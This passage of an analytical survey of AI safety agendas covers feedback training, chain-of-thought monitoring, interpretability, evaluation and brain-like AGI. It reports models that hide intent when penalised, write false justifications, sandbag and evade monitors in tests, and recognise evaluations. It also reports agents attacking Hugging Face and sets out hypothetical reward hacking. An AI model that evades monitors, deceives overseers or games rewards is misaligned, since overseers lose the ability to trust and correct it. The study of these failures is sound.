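Timing strengthened the argument. Christiano guessed that alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. AI that arrives early is also more likely to be prosaic. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within 15 years, and would be prosaic in 60% of those cases but only 10% of the later ones, the overall chance of prosaic AGI is 25%. But if the early cases count ten times as much, prosaic AGI accounts for about half of the total importance. The work might also keep some value if AGI needed a new idea, since AGI would probably still use many of the same techniques.

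He thought the prosaic case would be dangerous if nobody had prepared for it. He imagined an organisation run by a reinforcement learning system trained to maximise profit. It might make cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort rivals, and its shareholders could benefit only while they controlled its hardware and its reward. Developers could agree to use only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

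Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that the field needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that infeasibility is hard to establish, because the claim has to cover every method anyone might think of. If alignment was infeasible, he wanted strong evidence of that early, since avoiding catastrophe would then depend on coordination between developers.

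In later comments on his essay, Christiano and Alex Turner, another safety researcher, discussed what reward does to a system. Christiano had written that nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes rather than maximise some easily calculated score. Turner answered that reward changes how a system thinks and need not become its goal, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that does carry out human wishes. Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to choose such rewards. He agreed that a system can earn a lot of reward without trying to, and Turner thought people could therefore infer little about a system's thinking from a high score. On either view, developers need both a good reward and a way to check what their training has produced.

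Ten years later, Christiano's 10% looks cautious. His premise that alignment proposals depend only weakly on details such as architecture and optimisation method has held up less well, because those details are already critical to some of today's most widely used safety methods. He did allow that they might eventually become critical.

### DeepMind's assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI. The first of its five assumptions is that frontier AI will continue to come from the current paradigm, which it defines as using more computation and data, turning these into ability through learning and search, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. The paradigm also includes tools and the software around a model.

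Their reasons are partly practical. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that developers could add to existing training at short notice. They also think planning against a risk requires some model of how people will build the technology.

The assumption could fail in two ways. First, progress within the paradigm might slow drastically before AI becomes dangerous. Shah and colleagues counter that computation, data and better algorithms drove past progress, that all three can plausibly grow at their historical rates for another five years, and that this growth will keep producing useful gains. Second, a new paradigm might replace the current one. They counter that the current paradigm has a large lead in expertise and investment, that its continued success reduces the incentive to fund rivals, and that no mature alternative shows similar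 promise.

The argument against a slowdown has held up well since 2025. The argument against replacement is weaker, because it relies on people and money moving slowly between fields. AI systems that do research could explore a neglected method without spending years retraining as specialists, and a data centre built for today's networks might also run whatever replaces them.

If progress stalled, much of DeepMind's safety research would become less relevant, but so would the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm replaced current deep learning instead, many of DeepMind's plans would no longer be appropriate, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

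Some threats to the plan could arise without a new paradigm. Shah and colleagues discuss "goal drift", in which a model reasons so powerfully while in use that its concepts change, and its goals with them. This could undo any safety its training had given it. They set the risk aside for three reasons. First, Cotra had predicted that AI would lag behind people for a long time at learning how to learn. Second, the ARC tests, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, measured the same skill. Third, today's architectures sacrifice long sequential reasoning so that training can run in parallel.

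All three reasons are weaker now. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer moves than the human baseline when its software let it keep its reasoning. Its architecture also repeats some of its sequential processing without writing anything down. Shah and colleagues recommended watching this ability for signs that the risk was becoming more plausible, and it has grown quickly. None of this shows that Astra's goals drift.

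DeepMind's plan is to train an aligned model and, in case that fails, to limit the harm a misaligned one could do. The second part is often called AI control. Most of the first part depends on someone or something being able to judge what the model does.

### Training from feedback

In training from human feedback, people compare two answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

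P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring answers. With AI feedback, another model judges the answers, often against a written set of principles. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as the usual judge in this kind of training.

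Judges can reward only what they can recognise, so someone who can't find the flaw in a long proof will reward it if it looks right. Scalable oversight tries to keep judgements accurate as AI becomes more capable than its judges, by giving the judges help from AI. In one version, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Another version is iterated distillation and amplification, the scheme in MTAIR's most detailed diagram.

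Shah and colleagues call this "amplified oversight" and expect it to use a lot of resources. They therefore propose a less resource-intensive monitor that checks everything and sends only the most suspicious cases for full review. Errors at the two stages add up, so if the monitor forwards 90% of bad actions and the full review recognises 90% of those, 19% still get through.

Some evidence suggests that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, for cheating on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). But GPT-4o was reading o3-mini's written reasoning, so its success depended on that reasoning being informative.

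A later test shows that extra information can also make a judge worse. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse, so the result may not generalise. Plausible excuses in the reasoning may have misled the reviewer. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, which is a concern for any scheme that uses AI to help judge AI.

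Feedback training needs a system whose behaviour a score can shape, a judge who can tell good work from bad, and training situations that resemble real use. Pachocki gives an example where the situations didn't match. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had learned elsewhere.

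Heavier use of reinforcement learning could also damage the agenda. A model that has learned from human text starts with human concepts, and some developers strengthen its good tendencies by choosing that text carefully. Pachocki warns that these tendencies may not survive enough training on very hard objectives. The model can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still look aligned but come to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks another developer's model probably did this in a recent cybersecurity incident. Developers have begun to use more computation for later training stages than for pretraining, so the influence of human text may already be weakening in ordinary deep learning.

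### Monitoring written reasoning

A language model can do only a limited amount of work before producing each word, because the information passes through a limited number of layers. On harder problems, the model writes down an intermediate result and feeds it back in as input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to a person working on paper. Another model or a person can read the resulting text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intent.

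According to Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, monitoring a model's chain of thought is useful because models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggle to suppress information even when told to. Pachocki adds that if developers score only the result, the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that when developers broke that rule by penalising "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several leading companies, nonetheless called monitoring promising, while accepting that it would miss some misbehaviour. Investigators later reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack from the reasoning the agents had left behind.

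A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches an answer. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications. Written reasoning that omits a hint can still be useful, because the hint can influence the written steps without being named.

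A separate danger is that models learn to control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* introduced a test in which models had to solve problems while following restrictions on their reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" when thinking about genetics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such restrictions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. Larger models had more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being.

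Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

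The evasion results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. Astra may therefore be the safer model, but if a later model behaves worse, developers will be less able to detect it.

Astra can also do much more than other models without writing out its reasoning. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task with no chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the next best model succeeded on 20% of such tasks, Astra would succeed on about 68%.

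Part of the explanation seems to be an architectural change called recurrent depth. In a conventional model, information passes through each layer once before the model produces the next word. A looped model feeds the output of a later layer back into an earlier one, so the same layers process it again. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, notes that looped models in some studies matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives every developer a reason to copy the design. The intermediate results inside the loop are lists of numbers that people can't read, sometimes called "neuralese".

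OpenAI used only a limited amount of looping. Pachocki said the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several critics accepted that looping might not have made Astra much harder to monitor, but feared that other companies would use it more heavily. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to track this by estimating how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. It builds on a measure from Google DeepMind, and Redwood wants companies to publish such information about their architectures.

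A ban on looping would not preserve written reasoning by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also reason better without writing when their pretraining achieves lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary, successful pretraining can weaken a safety method that relies on written reasoning.

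The same research found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. This seems to conflict with the March result, in which more reinforcement learning reduced control, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards. OpenAI treats both reasoning without text and control over text as imperfect proxies, but says that together they indicate that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor. Pachocki gives the further reason that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

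Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the reasoning, Y is the output and H measures uncertainty. If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, that distinction contributes one bit of information when the reasoning always reveals which it is, and none when the reasoning is no help. The method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, which should reduce the incentive to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks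 can produce readable reasoning on its own.

The more important question is whether such methods work on a frontier model. A reward for informative text doesn't force a model to write out reasoning it can do internally, and companies would have to use the method even if it made their models slower or less capable. OpenAI's trend from Sol to Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is in the wrong direction. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, which reports that the model is even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

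### Interpretability

Reasoning that never becomes text still passes through the network's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates from its input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce behaviour. If they could do this reliably, they could still inspect hidden reasoning.

One simple tool is a probe. Researchers collect a network's activations on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train a small classifier on them:

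P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the classifier learns. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception, such as a formal tone. To check this, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's honesty changes. Mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious aim of tracing the steps by which parts of the network produce a result.

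Understanding AI notes that this work has so far yielded many insights but few practical methods for supervising models. OpenAI is now trying to put it to use. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including the interpretability firm Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse model internals and help monitor and debug training runs. Pachocki hopes to combine monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that have direct access to activations.

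Interpretability needs access to a network's parameters and activations, a way to check what the activations mean, and meanings that stay the same long enough for the tools to work. Developers have this access to any neural network on their own computers, but the other two conditions are less secure. In a looped model, the same layer processes the information several times, and a probe trained on the first pass could misread the second. A larger architectural change may require entirely new tools.

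If the model kept learning after release, its activations could gradually change meaning while the probe stayed the same. The probe would still give confident scores, and its errors would show only if someone tested it on new examples. Written reasoning often helps with such tests because it gives clues about what the model was doing when a pattern appeared, so interpretability becomes both more valuable and harder to verify when the reasoning is hidden.

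Developers could also make a probe unreliable themselves. Shah and colleagues warn that using any monitor as a training signal may teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of abandoning it. This risk applies to probes as much as to monitors that read text, so developers would need to avoid training the model to stop triggering the probe.

### Evaluation before release

Companies test a model before they release it and use the results to decide what protections it needs. A typical evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its responses against predefined criteria. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions tests of whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also observes models in real use and has AI agents search for situations that provoke misbehaviour.

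Even a perfect record on such tests allows only a limited conclusion. If a model passes n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, or 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that the model doesn't change.

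Learning after release would violate the second assumption, because each copy would come to differ from the network the developers tested. If 1,000 customers each had a copy that kept learning, retesting every copy weekly would take 52,000 rounds of tests a year. Developers still mostly freeze parameters, so the assumption has not fully failed. But changes to a frozen model's notes, tools or harness can also make old test results misleading.

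A fixed model can also recognise when it is being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for written signs that six models suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, these signs appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real episodes with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of them than GPT-6 Astra did. The gap between the test and real episodes suggests that models can often tell tests from real use.

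OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about what a test was measuring helped explain the gap. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production, so the scores were useful for comparing models but less reliable as estimates of how often each would misbehave.

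Better models will also notice flaws in tests that earlier ones missed, such as inconsistent tool responses or an obstacle that looks planted, so evaluators have to make their tests more realistic with each generation. They also have to know when a model suspects a test, which they now often learn by reading its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning without text, a low rate of written suspicion will become weaker evidence that they didn't suspect a test.

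### When a feature disappears

Looping, heavier reinforcement learning and learning after release all fall within current deep learning. These changes can therefore undermine a safety agenda even if the forecast that originally justified it, that current deep learning will produce HLMI, is correct.

The sum over routes should include this risk. In the first worked example, deep learning had a 60% chance of producing HLMI. The safety agenda had a 50% chance of working if it did and a 10% chance otherwise, for a total of 34%. Suppose the 50% applies only if some feature of today's systems lasts until HLMI, the feature has an even chance of lasting, and the agenda's chance drops to 10% without it. The total is then 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.4 × 0.1, or 22%, although the probability of each route is unchanged.

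Several agendas may also fail together. Overseers and evaluators both use models' written reasoning, so a move to hidden reasoning would weaken oversight and evaluation as well as chain-of-thought monitoring. A funder who split her money equally among the four agendas would be less diversified than she appeared. Interpretability offers some protection because hidden reasoning increases the need for it, but continual learning could damage both interpretability and evaluation.

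| Agenda | Feature needed | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training from feedback with scalable oversight | Behaviour that a score can shape, a judge who can recognise good work, and training situations that resemble real use | Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason its way around its values, or learning after release that no judge supervises |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Difficult thinking that has to pass through readable text, which the model can't easily manipulate | Reasoning in hidden activations, greater control over the text, or training that penalises suspicious thoughts |
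| Interpretability | Access to activations with stable meanings, and a way to check those meanings | Parameters that keep changing, an architecture that existing tools misread, or training against the tools |
| Evaluation before release | A tested system that is the same as the one in use and behaves similarly in both settings | Learning after release, or recognition of tests that changes the model's behaviour |

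## Safety agendas made for other routes

Few researchers prepare for HLMI built by a route other than current deep learning, and most of them have no finished machine to experiment on. Their work is mostly argument about what such a machine would be like and what would make it dangerous. It is still worth a funder's attention, because other routes remove some of the main problems in language model safety and introduce different ones.

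### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes has worked on the safety of brain-like AGI since 2019. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he traces human intelligence mainly to one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He thinks this algorithm is more powerful than a language model. Nobody knows how it works, but he expects that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar.

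Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem learns everything from experience, much like a neural network that starts with random parameters. The steering subsystem is mostly hard-wired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. Byrnes places the reward function around the hypothalamus and brainstem, beneath the cortex. This function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function.

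A brain-like AGI would have the same division. An early account, *My AGI Threat Model*, gives it three parts that learn: a world model, a value function that rates imagined situations, and a planner that looks for actions leading to highly rated ones. Programmers write the fourth part, which calculates the reward. Byrnes assumes that the value function learns by some extension of temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

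V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

V(s) is the value of the present situation, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ discounts the future and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the machine values a situation at 2, then receives a reward of 5 and moves to a situation it values at 1. With no discount, the reward and the next value add up to 6, so the estimate of 2 was 4 too low. If α is 0.1, the machine raises the estimate to 2.4.

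The planner follows the learned values, and the reward only corrects them afterwards. This can go wrong if the reward differs from what the programmers want, or if the values differ from the reward. Byrnes thinks the second difference is unavoidable because the reward function and the value function take different inputs. Reward code might check whether someone has pressed a button, while the value function rates any idea in the world model, including the idea of rewriting the reward code. Programmers can't write rewards for ideas that the machine hasn't had yet.

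The machine would also keep learning after release, so its values could still change. Byrnes imagines one that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything has a mind, and stops valuing people above ants.

### The reward function

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses AlphaZero to show how much a few characters of code can change what an algorithm learns to do. AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the same algorithm becomes very good at losing.

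Finding the right reward for a machine that acts in the world is much harder. A programmer might want to punish lying, but code can only punish the lies it detects, so it also teaches the machine to avoid getting caught. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026) goes through the obvious candidates for a reward function. If an AI is rewarded each time a supervisor presses an "approve" button, a capable planner could get more reward by kidnapping the supervisor's children. Replacing the button with a trained classifier doesn't help, because the inputs that score highest on a classifier are usually bizarre and unlike anything in its training data. Byrnes compares this to paying a clever person for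 years to get high marks from a language model judge, which would probably lead her to a very good jailbreak.

Reward models for today's language models have the same weakness. Byrnes considers language models a mostly separate topic because they still choose actions mainly by imitating human text. One reader of his 2025 proposal thought the two topics were closer, since reinforcement learning is a growing part of language model training too. That objection has become stronger as developers use more computation after pretraining. If the trend continues, reward design will matter on the deep learning route as well.

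Byrnes's worry doesn't depend on reward becoming a system's goal, which Turner argues need not happen. Byrnes accepts that these algorithms don't optimise the reward perfectly, but thinks the danger comes from the machine having no concern of its own for whether people live or die. A machine that wanted a mixture of paperclips and staples would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips.

Byrnes gives three conditions for his agenda to be useful. Human intelligence must come mostly from learning algorithms that people can understand. Somebody must eventually build HLMI by copying or reinventing those algorithms, and must do so before anyone builds it by another route. He chose the work because he thinks this route is likely and neglected, and he doesn't claim that brain-like AGI would be easier to align than other kinds.

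The third condition is the most doubtful. Byrnes guesses that language models will level off before they reach AGI by his definition, though he admitted in December 2025 that they hadn't levelled off yet, and progress since then has been fast. *My research agenda and work* argues that language models with added systems for continual learning and self-direction are the most likely route to AI capable of taking over, but accepts that a brain-like system could overtake them. Byrnes's argument from neglect depends much less on confidence about the route. He says researchers have put far less effort into the brain-like case than into language models, so one more researcher could make a larger difference there.

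### Byrnes's two plans

At the end of 2025, Byrnes had two broad ideas for aligning a brain-like AGI and thought both had severe problems. The first is to give the machine a specific desire, such as wanting to follow the law, by finding the relevant concept in its world model and attaching a high value to it. But the machine would keep learning, and its concept of "the law" might change until it no longer matched what the developers meant.

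The second plan is to build something like human social instincts into the reward function. Some people turn out wise and kind, so Byrnes knows that at least one reward function can produce wise and kind people. He spent much of 2025 on two parts of the human reward function, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. A person gets Sympathy Reward from thinking that a friend feels good. Approval Reward comes from thinking that a friend feels good about *them*, and over time it produces pride in being honest or helpful.

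Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) examines what would happen if programmers put these rewards into a powerful machine. Sympathy alone could lead it to force constant artificial pleasure on everyone. He hopes the pride produced by Approval Reward would prevent this, because the machine would want to be the kind of agent that respects people's wishes. He would leave out two hostile human drives, the pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to provoke enemies.

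The reward code would have to recognise when the machine was thinking about a person's feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the machine learn about emotions by watching people, then using interpretability tools to find and label the concepts it has formed. If developers keep updating the machine's reactions from new labels, it will eventually meet situations in which the labels no longer match what the developers meant. If they stop, the old reactions will lose their original meaning as the machine's understanding changes. Byrnes finds both options unpleasant but leans towards continued updating, partly because human values already develop that way.

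Another difficulty is that many people are honest partly because they might get caught, and a superintelligence could be powerful enough to be sure that it wouldn't be. Byrnes argued both sides of this in writing and ended up thinking that some pride is robust, since a person can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can neither catch nor reward them.

How a machine acquires its pride may therefore matter. A person might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts or because he loves wine. Byrnes distrusts the first path for AI because a machine that seeks approval can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He prefers to start with a strong dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He explains his own temperament the same way.

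This leads Byrnes to his favourite plan, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, work out how people could protect themselves from misaligned superintelligence, and tell them. He assumes that other groups would be only months or a year or two behind the first, so people would have to act on the advice quickly, and they might not believe it. Byrnes says he expects the plan to fail but likes the alternatives even less.

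A commenter on the *Notes* proposed making AI averse to risk instead, citing William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley's *Risk-Averse AIs*. The machine's utility from resources would rise quickly and then flatten, as in:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100)

With x in dollars, a guaranteed $500 has a utility of 0.993, and the universe has a utility of 1. A 50% chance of seizing the universe has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the machine would take the $500 and cooperate.

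Byrnes replied that a preference for guaranteed payments would also lead the machine to give flattering advice that earned a certain $500, even if the advice would not stop a rogue superintelligence later. Honest advice might be ignored, and if a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, honest advice has to work more than half the time to be the better choice. He thinks protecting the world is too hard for that. The commenter disputed his probabilities and said that all developers could adopt the method cheaply, which would leave fewer rogue systems to worry about. They did not resolve the disagreement. Risk aversion looks more promising for work that people can check than for the strategic advice Byrnes wants.

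He next plans to study how innate drives of different strengths produce different human personalities, because a useful plan has to explain why some people become truthful and others don't. After years of work, the agenda has a more clearly defined problem and some candidate ingredients for a solution, but no reward function that a programmer could use.

### Whole brain emulation

In 2017, Eth rated emulation much safer than neuromorphic AI because an emulated person would already have memories, habits and values, and nobody would have to write them down. He ranked AI written from scratch between the two, and his sketch of expected safety against similarity to the human brain was a J-shaped curve with neuromorphic AI at the bottom.

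Eth gave several further reasons to prefer emulation. Small copying errors may do little harm, since brains tolerate small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about identifying antisocial people and could screen emulations. If an antisocial emulation passed the screening, it would start as one human-level mind among billions, whereas an AI written from scratch could start out far more capable than any person. The brain's messy structure would also make the emulation hard to improve quickly.

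His argument depends on human values surviving very unusual conditions. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes worries that human social instincts may have good effects only in someone who lives at human speed, in a human society, with others of comparable power. He was writing about AGI with copied instincts, but the concern applies to emulations too. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an emulation that saw a psychiatrist once a week would live through 19 years between appointments, so screening before the first run would be a poor guide to what the emulation was like by the tenth session.

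Hanson expected emulations in a mature economy to be more patient and law-abiding than most people today and to make fewer mistakes, which would help them build later AI safely. But he also expected much fiercer economic competition, and Eth acknowledged that competing firms might then treat safeguards as luxuries and drop them.

The other worry is that research aimed at emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first, because neuromorphic AI needs only some general principles of how the brain processes information, while emulation needs the details. Bostrom concluded that even someone who considers emulation safer might do better to support AI written from scratch.

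The disagreement is about how the probability taken from one route would be divided between the other two. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if emulation comes first, 50% if AI written from scratch does, and 30% if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that a research programme makes AI written from scratch ten percentage points less likely to come first. If six of those points go to emulation and four to neuromorphic AI, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 6 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.2, or one point. If three go to emulation and seven to neuromorphic AI, it falls by half a point. With these numbers, the programme helps only if more than 40% of the shifted probability goes to emulation.

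Eth wanted to make emulation more likely to arrive before neuromorphic AI by speeding up work on nanoscale probes, which he thought neuromorphic AI could probably do without. The probes would also make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before AI written from scratch, but he argued that this effect would be smaller. Emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together, so speeding one up by a few years could change which came first. A similar speedup is less likely to reverse the order of two technologies that are decades apart.

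Koene (2024) favours emulation research for a different reason from Eth. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, he argues that if computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce AGI, further scaling will probably not be worth the price. Researchers would then need new algorithms, perhaps from the brain, and he recommends emulating real circuits to see how the brain's different algorithms work together. This makes sense as a hedge on capability, but for safety it is close to what Bostrom feared, because someone who had learned those algorithms could put them in a machine without copying anyone's values.

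Emulating a human brain was still a remote prospect in 2026. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Other scientists used it in a simple simulation that predicted some of the fly's responses to taste. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, after recording the activity of many of the same neurons in the living animal. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

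Anders Sandberg and Bostrom proposed slicing and scanning dead brains and using separate experiments to fill in the missing activity. Eth doubted that this would be enough, because much of the brain's processing happens through chemistry inside cells and synapses, which a wiring diagram doesn't record. The fly and mouse maps show that scanning plus recording can yield useful models without nanoscale probes. They are far from showing that a copied animal would keep its temperament, which is what matters for safety.

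Byrnes would like scanning to arrive before anyone builds brain-like AGI. If AGI comes first, he writes in the *Notes*, its owners might have at most a year or two to invent the scanner with its help, possibly as injectable nanobots that read trillions of synapses. He considers that a long shot, and the emulations would still need careful work to prevent changes in personality.

### Objective-driven AI

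LeCun makes a safety claim for planning with a world model as well as a claim about ability. He calls the design objective-driven AI. The system carries out the plan whose predicted result has the lowest total cost:

cost of plan a = T(s) + G₁(s) + G₂(s) + …

Here s is the predicted result of plan a, and T measures how far s is from completing the task. Each G is a guardrail, a cost that developers build in and users can't remove. A household robot might have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near a person. LeCun thinks this design would be safer than a language model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that defeat the training.

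The design does separate functions that a language model mixes together. Engineers could test a guardrail on thousands of simulated situations without running the robot, and block a plan before the robot started it. They would also know which part of the system was supposed to contain its goals, which nobody knows for a network trained on text.

G is hard to write because no sensor measures harm directly. Engineers can use a rough substitute, such as the distance between blade and skin, or train a network to recognise harm from examples. Either way, the planner searches for plans that score well, including those that the guardrail misjudges. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful and complete the task better than any safe plan. A guardrail that catches 99.9% of harmful plans lets ten through, and the planner will choose one of the ten. Giving the search more computing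 power makes this worse, because it finds more harmful plans that the guardrail misses.

The size of the penalty is also a problem. If breaking a guardrail carries a penalty of 50 but improves the task score by 100, the robot will break it. If the penalty is infinite and applies to any predicted risk, the robot may never pick up the knife.

Byrnes called LeCun's treatment of these built-in costs cursory and flawed, though he credited LeCun with having a proposal, which most researchers in the area don't. His general argument in *RL and search* applies to any agent that searches for actions that score well on a coded objective. LeCun's design avoids one problem the argument raises. In most forms of model-based reinforcement learning, a penalty that has never been triggered has not yet affected the system's goals, so a clever system might delete the penalty in advance. LeCun's planner applies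 its guardrails to predicted results, before anything has gone wrong. But the design also includes a learned critic that estimates costs beyond the planning horizon, and its estimates could be wrong for events it has never encountered.

LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails step by step, as they made jet engines reliable. Byrnes agrees that this works today, when programmers can switch off a misbehaving agent and patch the fault. He thinks it stops working once an agent can predict being switched off and plan around it. They disagree partly about how much warning people would get from weaker systems. But even with plenty of warning, someone has to know what to write in the next version of the guardrail, and LeCun's design doesn't specify that.

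### Hybrids

Statistical-symbolic hybrids have a smaller safety literature than the other routes. Researchers usually hope that the readable, symbolic part will contain the system's goals, limits and main reasoning steps.

In a system that recommends medicines, a neural network might read a patient's notes and produce statements such as "allergic to penicillin", which a rule engine would combine with medical rules. People could check that the rules don't contradict each other, that none of them allows penicillin for an allergic patient, and that each recommendation follows from the statements. Formal verification could prove some of these properties for every possible input to the rule engine. The rule engine's recorded steps are the calculation that produced the recommendation. A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer, since it may have done so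 in some other way.

The network that turns notes into statements would remain opaque. If a recommendation depends on ten statements, and the network gets each right 99% of the time with independent errors, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. In about one case in ten, the rule engine would apply its rules correctly to at least one false statement, and the neat record of its steps might make the mistake more convincing.

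Writing the symbols by hand doesn't remove this problem. In the *Notes*, Byrnes considers a similar idea, in which programmers would hand-craft a machine's concepts of human emotions. He objects that listing the concepts is the easy part, and that most of the work is connecting each one to sights, sounds and situations. The machine has to learn those connections. In a hybrid, the word "harm" could appear in a clear rule while its meaning depended on millions of learned parameters.

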